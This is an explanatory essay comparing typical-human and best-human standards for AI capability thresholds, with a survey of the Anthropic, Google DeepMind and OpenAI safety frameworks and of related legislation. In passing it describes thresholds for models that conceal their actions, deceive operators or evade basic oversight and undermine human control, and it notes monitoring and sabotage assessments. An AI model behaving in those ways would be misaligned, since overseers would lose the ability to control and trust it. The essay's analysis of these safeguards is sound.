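# Typical Humans or the Best Humans: Setting Capability Thresholds for AI Safety

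## The two standards and what a safety trigger is for

A capability threshold is a stated level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability at which a developer or regulator must act, such as by adding safeguards or stopping training. The threshold and the action together form an if-then rule called a safety trigger. These rules let a company keep building while its systems are harmless, and commit it to precautions before it has a finished product and a reason to postpone them.

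Suppose a company promises that if a model can talk someone with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen, the company will secure the model's files against theft and block requests for such help before release. It makes this promise while its models are still far from this ability, and it tests each new one. Eventually a model passes the test and the company has to act. The safeguards must already exist if the company set the threshold at the point of danger, but it has time to build them if it set the threshold somewhat lower. The lead time is the interval between the trigger firing and the danger becoming possible.

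The AI developer Anthropic published an early policy of this type in 2023. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes it as a series of levels, inspired by biosafety levels, that pair dangerous capabilities with containment or deployment measures.

Ability in chemistry or persuasion has no natural unit, so people who write thresholds often compare AI systems with humans. Under the typical-human standard, a system reaches the threshold when it matches an ordinary person, usually the median of some population, across a broad set of cognitive tasks. Under the ceiling standard, it has to match the best that any human mind has achieved. Both standards came from a dispute over the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle many kinds of task rather than one, and were not originally safety rules.

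Comparing the two standards requires some statistical terms. The median is the score with half the group above it and half below. Someone at the 90th percentile outscores 90 percent of the group. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the group's average. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. If IQ scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the 90th percentile is about 119 and the 99th about 135.

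### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, helped popularise the term AGI and has described both levels. In a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview with Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argued that a system could meet a lower bar while still failing at things we expect of people, and that a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we believe that people have general intelligence.

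A system reaches "full AGI" when it can do everything that is possible for human cognition, including the work of extraordinary people, such as new theories in physics or mathematics, symphonies, and great literature. Legg separates this level from the lower one because a developer whose system does what most people do may still lack the "recipes and algorithms" behind exceptional feats. He places artificial superintelligence (ASI) beyond full AGI and admits that every definition of it he has tried has some significant problem.

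He proposes a two-phase test for minimal AGI. Examiners first run the system on perhaps thousands of tasks for which they know typical human performance, and the system must pass every one. If it does, a team with full access to its internals gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI for practical purposes.

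Legg did not think the systems of December 2025 would pass. They spoke about 150 languages and knew about the small New Zealand town where he grew up, but they were poor at learning new skills over an extended period and unreliable at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. A system with this uneven profile exceeds experts on some tasks and falls below ordinary people on others.

For Legg, minimal AGI marks the point in history when machines join the same broad category as human minds. He did not present it as the moment when the world changes. He pointed out that the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein and will not invent the successor to quantum theory. Using minimal AGI as a safety trigger gives it a purpose he did not design it for.

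### Hassabis and the 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the word AGI for systems closer to the top of human ability. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he defined it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which gives his words in translation. "And I mean all," he said in a Davos interview covered by heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, where he also tied the value of such a system to breakthroughs. Beyond solving existing conjectures, it would have to produce ground-breaking ones, as a new Einstein would, or do in art what Picasso or Mozart did.

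In New Delhi he turned this into what he calls the Einstein Test. A developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive on its own at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. If it could, Hassabis said, that would be AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he was still proposing the test later that year.

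The cut-off date is necessary because any ordinary language model has already read about relativity, so nobody can run the test on a model in use. The developer has to train a separate model on far less text. A pass would show how powerful the training method is, but a failure might only reflect the shortage of text. The human comparison is also uncertain, because only one person made the discovery, and no one knows how many physicists of 1911 would have made it with the same books and enough time. Hassabis offers the test as a sufficient sign of AGI, but a system could pass it and still make mistakes in simple mathematics, the kind of inconsistency he complained of in the same speech.

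In September 2026 the two men adopted a common definition of AGI as a system with every cognitive ability that the human brain has. It appears in the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that they direct with James Manyika of Google. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the directors conceded current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and that Legg thought it premature to declare AGI achieved. The definition leaves open which standard applies, because an average brain and Einstein's are both human brains.

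### A ladder of percentiles

Three years earlier, Morris and colleagues, including Legg, had tried to replace the single threshold with a series of levels. They grade a system on generality (the breadth of tasks it can handle) and performance (how well it does them compared with people).

| Level | Performance | A narrow system they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
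| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, the voice assistant |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on a few. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but lower on most tasks, including mathematics. That rating is now only of historical interest, but the scale is still in use.

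The comparison is only with "skilled adults", which for a task such as writing in English means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. The 50th percentile of skilled adults is close to the typical human when nearly everyone has the skill, but far above it when few people do. A system that matches the median programmer, for example, programs better than almost all adults. Morris and colleagues thought Competent best fit Legg's definition, but for rare skills it sets a much higher bar than typical human ability.

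At the other end, the 99th percentile is still some way below the single best performer. Among a million people with a skill, ten thousand are above the 99th percentile. The ceiling standard is set at the level of the best performer, which falls between Exceptional and Superhuman.

### Too low or too high

In 2023, Legg described AGI as "better than typical human performance" on nearly every cognitive task ordinary people can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected that this was like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He argued that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, or even the best one, because a calculator should be right every time.

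He also held that the field had previously agreed on more. About eighteen months earlier, he had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would come, with five tasks as the criteria. Morris and colleagues list them as understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. By Marcus's count, ordinary untrained people could do three of the five.

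Legg had made the opposite complaint in the statement Marcus was attacking. He wrote that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans would not pass it, and he took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made. The term "human-level" is also misleading if it means the level of Einstein. Almost every human would then be below that level, and a reader who hears that AI has not reached human level may wrongly conclude that machines cannot yet do what ordinary people do.

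Marcus and Legg are partly arguing about different things. Marcus's calculator example concerns reliability, and a standard could address it by requiring a system to do ordinary things dependably, without requiring genius. Legg's later test partly does this by disqualifying a system after one failure. The rest of their disagreement is about the term AGI, whose meaning has shifted. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term AGI mean superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, who worked with Legg before the term caught on, went further and called the human level "an arbitrary point."

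Goertzel is right that human-level ability is an arbitrary point if the question is how far machine intelligence can go. It is less arbitrary for safety, because locks, exams, background checks and police forces are designed for adversaries with roughly human abilities. Marcus feared that a low bar would let companies declare success too soon. But if the declaration triggers precautions, an early one costs money and causes delay, while a late one leaves people exposed. A bar that is too low for a marketing claim may therefore suit a safety trigger.

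### Three ambiguities

Morris and colleagues observed that Legg's original definition did not specify which tasks or which people it refers to. The group of people whose performance defines the human level is the reference population, and choosing a different one can change a threshold greatly. Most adults cannot write a working program, so the median adult scores close to zero on a programming test, and very weak systems exceed that score. The same systems would fail if they were compared with professional programmers. The threshold also depends on whether the people may use tools, which Morris and colleagues left undecided. They gave the example of a self-driving car. If drivers now have electronic assistance, comparing the car with an unassisted driver is not the most informative comparison.

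It is also unclear whether one person has to do everything or whether each task can have a different champion. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis recalled the 1997 match between Deep Blue and the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He said Kasparov's mind impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could play it on an equal footing and also speak five languages, drive a car and engage in politics. That compares the machine with one versatile person. But a list that runs from Einstein to Picasso to Mozart describes a composite, and no human being has ever met a standard that takes the best physicist for physics and the best composer for music.

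The share of people who reach a standard on every task depends heavily on how strongly abilities correlate across tasks. Suppose they were uncorrelated. Half of all people would reach the median on one task, a quarter would reach it on both of two tasks, and about one in a thousand, or (1/2)¹⁰, would reach it on all of ten. The share falls faster at the 99th percentile, which one person in a million would reach on all of three tasks and one in ten billion on all of five. That is fewer than one person among the roughly eight billion alive. If abilities were perfectly correlated, the same people would reach the standard on every task, so the shares would stay at one in two and one in a hundred however many tasks there were.

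Real abilities fall between these extremes, and where they fall determines how much the single-person and composite readings differ. The typical-human standard has the same problem, because a system that had to match the median on every one of thousands of tasks would be more consistent across them than nearly any actual person. Morris and colleagues noted that individual humans are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently across all tasks.

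Even the best individuals rely on teams and accumulated culture. Einstein used a geometry that nineteenth-century mathematicians had built, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him apply it. The 1911 test gives the system this inherited knowledge as training data, so it measures only the last step. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it also played strategies that, according to Hassabis, professionals had not found in hundreds of years. It thus surpassed both Lee and, on those points, the tradition that trained him.

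The AI side of the comparison can also be a group. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may come as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. If so, a developer that tests one copy of a model against one person could report a capability level well below what a thousand cooperating copies would reach. Neither standard specifies whether to compare those thousand copies with one expert or with a laboratory full of experts.

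### Five tests for a trigger

A good definition of AGI is not necessarily a good safety trigger. A threshold works well as a trigger if it tracks harm, gives enough lead time, raises few false alarms, can be measured, and is hard to game.

A threshold tracks harm when systems above it can do damage that systems below it cannot. This is difficult for any broad standard because a system's abilities can be uneven. Morris and colleagues warned of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while still failing Legg's test on some visual puzzle. Morris and colleagues also expected the type of risk to change from level to level. Below Expert, they thought most harm would come from human misuse or accident. They expected economic disruption at Expert, and many of the extreme concerns, such as a system that deceives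 its operators, at Exceptional and above. These are reasoned guesses, not based on experiments, but they are concrete enough to check.

A safety trigger has to fire early enough to leave time for the response. Changing a filter may take days, and securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service may take years. If a danger begins only at the ceiling, a trigger at the typical-human level could provide the whole interval between the two levels as lead time. Legg put that interval at three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. If the danger begins below the ceiling, a trigger set there fires too late.

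A lower threshold usually means both more lead time and more false alarms, so it makes little sense to judge a threshold on only one of these. For example, a rule that reacted to any superhuman performance would have fired in 1997, when Deep Blue played chess at the level of the best human in the world, even though Deep Blue endangered nobody. Every false alarm costs the developer money and makes the next alarm easier to ignore.

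Talk of AGI has been weakest on measurement. Fortune (2025) reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, considered the concept too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Later events have supported her. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both suggested that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

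Even on a well-defined test, an AI system's score can depend on the software used to run the test. The same report gives Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a test set for scoring AI systems) in which an agent has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A trigger set at 80 percent would have fired only in the second case.

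The last test concerns cheating, which works differently for safety triggers than for ordinary benchmarks. Marcus pointed out that a model can do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions, or because the answers were in its training data. Both inflate the score, which suits a company that wants to advertise. A company that wants to avoid costly safeguards would rather its system look weak. Legg's rule that a single failure disqualifies a system is strict as a test for AGI, but it would be lax as a safety trigger, because a developer could stay below the threshold for years by leaving one ordinary task unsolved. Morris and colleagues require most tasks instead of all, which is harder to evade, but someone then has to set the percentage, and they declined to do so.

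## Which humans current safety frameworks name

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a voluntary safety framework that pairs capability thresholds with actions. Each company starts from a specific danger, such as a biological weapon or runaway progress in AI research, and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause it. None uses the typical-human standard or the ceiling standard. Some thresholds mention people a model might help or replace, and several mention no people at all.

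Safety researchers use the word "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. For a fixed task, the less skilled the person, the more capable the model has to be to help them. A model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen has to supply nearly everything the beginner lacks, so it needs to know far more biology than the beginner does. A threshold that mentions novices therefore requires more than a novice's ability. By contrast, a model that can replace a mid-career engineer has roughly that engineer's ability.

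### Anthropic's graduates, specialists and research staff

The least skilled people mentioned in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, appear in its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Most adults have no such degree, so even these people know more about the task than the typical human.

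For novel weapons, the policy refers to people close to the top of a single field. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "small number" means hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the weapon would be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. If there are 400 such specialists among roughly eight billion people, each is one person in 20 million. The model only has to match a specialist's contribution to one project, even if it does everything else badly.

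The policy does not use a human level to set its threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The threshold applies when a company relies heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and concealing what it does. Companies that use identical models differently could therefore be on different sides of the threshold.

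The last threshold, for automated research and development (R&D), is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly in part because of automated research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further if it continues. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

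In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would make two years of progress in one and grow by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because twice the research input does not always produce twice the progress.

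### The entry-level researcher disappears

Earlier versions of the policy used different comparisons. The first, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that called only for more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify stronger safeguards. Its tests of autonomy at the time used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026). Such tests measure the length of the work a model can do by the time an expert needs for it, but they don't define how the expert ranks among other people.

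In March 2025 Anthropic divided its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. The lower level gave the company an earlier warning, although entry-level researchers at leading AI companies are already highly selected.

The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, instead of relying on the determination alone. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says in it that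 adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may make sense.

The remaining threshold has also been difficult to define. In July 2026 Anthropic revised it so that it would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors.

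### Anthropic's research threshold in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through successive versions of the company's investor prospectus. Early in the month Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, basing this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

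If Anthropic had kept only the comparison with human researchers, the trigger would not have fired in November. The technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty, and found that it did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. As Zinner points out, this is compatible with the trigger firing, because the report's finding concerns a single model and the trigger concerned the company's expected progress.

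The pace was also hard to measure. In August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined an unredacted version of the company's risk report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

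A gap of 0.03 between an estimate and a threshold is too small to mean much when the measurement is this uncertain. The November decision is also hard for outsiders to check because it depends on forecasts that Anthropic has kept partly confidential. Allowing forecasts still makes sense, because by the time a trend in test scores shows faster progress, the research behind the tested models has already happened, and a company that waited for the scores would have less time to prepare.

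Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a plan, though the plan contains no automatic halt. The company intends to:

- pursue ambitious security research
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and search them for threats from employees or AI systems
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- find weaknesses in its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them
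- publish its progress, with outside review

Anthropic separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. But it promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. A similar promise applies if every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk.

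Anthropic went beyond the plan on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows the company to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

### Google DeepMind's actors and teams

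Legg and Hassabis have each proposed a test for AGI, but their company, Google DeepMind, uses neither as a safety trigger. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, relies mainly on Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company analyses the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the framework names "low to medium resourced actors". A model reaches the capability level if it gives them enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. The phrase describes the actors' resources but doesn't specify their skill, since a poorly funded group could include an excellent chemist and a rich one might have no scientists. The category therefore has no clear place on a scale from typical to best humans, although it would include an ordinary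 person with little money.

The level for cyberattacks names no actor. The level for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory, concerns a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company measures the model's effect on the people it targets and does not compare its persuasiveness with that of a typical speaker or the most gifted one.

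Google DeepMind sets two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, though Google DeepMind does not specify how much faster. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. If "any" means every team, the model has to match the strongest one. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which would count a model that cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaced.

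Google DeepMind recommends that developers protect a model's weights more strictly as the danger grows. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run the model. Using a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, the company recommends an enhanced level 2 for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated AI research. Level 4 could slow the company's own work considerably, and it stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level.

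In the April version it also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The tracked level for weapons involves the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the critical level, but less harm. The other tracked level applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Its definition mentions no human level of ability. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but only a model at a critical level needs a full safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

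The company obtained earlier triggers by lowering the level of harm required, though it could have named a less skilled group of people or a smaller share of a team's work instead. It also sets separate alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can gain lead time by testing more often or moving the alert threshold, without changing the humans in the definition.

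### OpenAI's novices, experts and engineers

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

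In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is close to Anthropic's science graduate. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The first Critical criterion names an expert instead of a novice, but the task is also much harder.

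For AI self-improvement, a High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their situation in 2024. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to using an ordinary member of a profession, though the engineer is still a strong performer in a selective occupation. Because the comparison is with an assistant for every researcher, a model could qualify by making a whole department as productive as it would be with that extra staff, even if the model's own strengths and weaknesses were nothing like an engineer's.

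OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, which it calls a leading indicator, or a sustained jump in the pace of progress, which it calls a lagging one. The jump must be large enough that, for several months, a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI would therefore wait for a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic acts at a doubling, but the two companies measure progress in different units.

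The cybersecurity thresholds name no human performer and refer to people only in describing what a model can do without them. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

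### Critical cyber capability and the Astra decision

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical cyber threshold to its unreleased model Astra after recent internal tests and expert assessments led it to conclude that it could not rule out that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026). It had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

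"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", and it shifts the burden of proof. Tests can miss some of a model's capabilities, and OpenAI acted before testing was finished, which gave it some lead time but risked a false alarm.

The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It added isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Automated monitors also began to read the model's written reasoning in every agentic use, including training, and could call in a security team to interrupt risky behaviour. OpenAI planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It released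 the model in September.

To reach its August conclusion, OpenAI had to judge what Astra could do to real, well-defended systems, not whether it was better than a typical hacker or the best one. The company therefore did not need to recruit elite attackers for comparison, though phrases such as "many" systems and "novel" strategies still leave room for judgement.

### Where the thresholds fall in the human range

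The table places each threshold on a scale from the typical human to the best, based on the people named in its wording. For the weapons thresholds that involve uplift, the position therefore describes the user, not the model.

| Threshold | Human referred to | Position between typical and best | Action set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Above typical | Maintain request screening, access controls and security |
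| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | One of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists | Near the best in one field | Extend protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None | None | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Its whole research staff, or double the earlier pace | A highly selected group, or none | Security research, full logging, alignment tests, outside review |
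| Google DeepMind: weapons, tracked and critical levels | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Skill unspecified | Safeguards and risk assessment; at critical, also a safety case and stronger security |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattack | None | None | Safeguards, safety case, enhanced level 2 security |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | People as targets | None | Safeguards, safety case, enhanced level 2 security |
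| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | None | None | Periodic risk assessments; further safeguards if needed |
| Google DeepMind: AI research acceleration | None; historical pace | None | Safeguards, safety case, level 3 security |
| Google DeepMind: AI research automation | Any Google team working on AI capabilities | A highly selected group | Safeguards, safety case, level 4 security |
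| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic technical background | Above typical | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Well above typical, or none | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | None | None | Security controls; safeguards for release and large-scale internal use |
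| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | None | None | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | A strong mid-career research engineer | Well above typical | Security controls |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | Beyond the best in one occupation, or none | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |

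No row uses the median of a general population. Google DeepMind's low-resourced actors might include ordinary people, but they are users of the model, not people its ability is measured against. OpenAI's superhuman research scientist would surpass the best human in one occupation. Anthropic's broadest comparison is with a whole research staff, which combines more skills than any individual has. Those skills all serve AI research, though, so the staff is far from a composite of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart.

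A threshold that compares AI with humans also needs to specify which year's tools those humans have, because people now work with AI. OpenAI compares its novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its comparison with specialists, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. If these dates moved forward each year, every new model would be compared with people who already had the previous one, and the measured uplift could stay small even while the total danger grew.

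Google DeepMind considers which models are currently available when it decides how to respond to a model that crosses a threshold. If another company's public model is similarly capable and has weak safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Its model still crosses the threshold, but the company can respond less strictly.

### Human performance in legislation

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But legislators have mostly defined the systems they regulate by computing power and the harms they fear by size, with few references to human ability.

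California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One kind of incident involves a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The phrase refers to human performance, but the law does not specify which experts it means or how to test the assistance.

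SB 53 also covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had a similar clause about crimes and set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. These clauses compare the model's conduct with human conduct, regardless of how skilled the model is.

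The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Because the definition compares models with other models, the standard rises as the technology advances, whereas a human standard would stay roughly the same. Developers who follow the code of practice that accompanies the Act define their own risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, so they choose which humans, if any, to compare models with.

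The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to the two standards. It defines artificial superintelligence partly as the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. The definition also requires long-term autonomy and a potential for self-modification that could escape human control. Its breadth resembles that of a definition of AGI, but the bill does not specify which humans the AI must match, so either standard could apply.

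*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit needs a measure of progress and a maximum rate. Neither has to refer to humans, but the limit would be hard to enforce, as the dispute over whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two shows.

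## Measuring the typical human

Before a company or regulator could use the typical-human standard, someone would have to turn "typical" into a number. They would choose a reference population, draw a sample from it, and give the sampled people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions. The people's scores are called a human baseline. They would then find where each AI system falls among those scores and state how uncertain that position is. Many existing baselines omit at least one of these steps.

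### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, propose a full procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

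Each faculty needs a set of tasks that isolate it as far as possible. Evaluators keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on the answers. An independent third party audits the tasks and results. The tasks range from easy to very hard for people, and they come in several formats because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores independently of ability.

The human sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States, and is otherwise demographically representative. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample, but they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which often require abilities that people develop fully only as adults and usually sharpen through schooling. The education requirement probably sets the standard above the median for all adults. Burnell and colleagues do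 not name a country, although the share of adults who finish secondary school varies greatly between countries.

For each faculty, evaluators combine a person's results into one score, do the same for the system, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile. A system can fail some tasks that most people can do and still score above the median in a faculty, because its other results make up for the failures. Legg's own test for minimal AGI is stricter, because a single failure disqualifies a system.

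Beating the median in all ten faculties is still demanding. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that does this as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But fewer than half of people would be above the median in all ten, because abilities are not perfectly correlated. Burnell and colleagues also consider a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, but are wary of using the sample's best score as a threshold because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

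Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: poor tasks, tasks that do not measure the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI output, which can vary widely when a system repeats a task. Measuring people adds sampling error. If a system outperforms exactly half of 100 randomly chosen people, the 95 percent confidence interval for its percentile in the population is about 40 to 60. With 1,000 people, it is about 47 to 53. A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population, such as university students.

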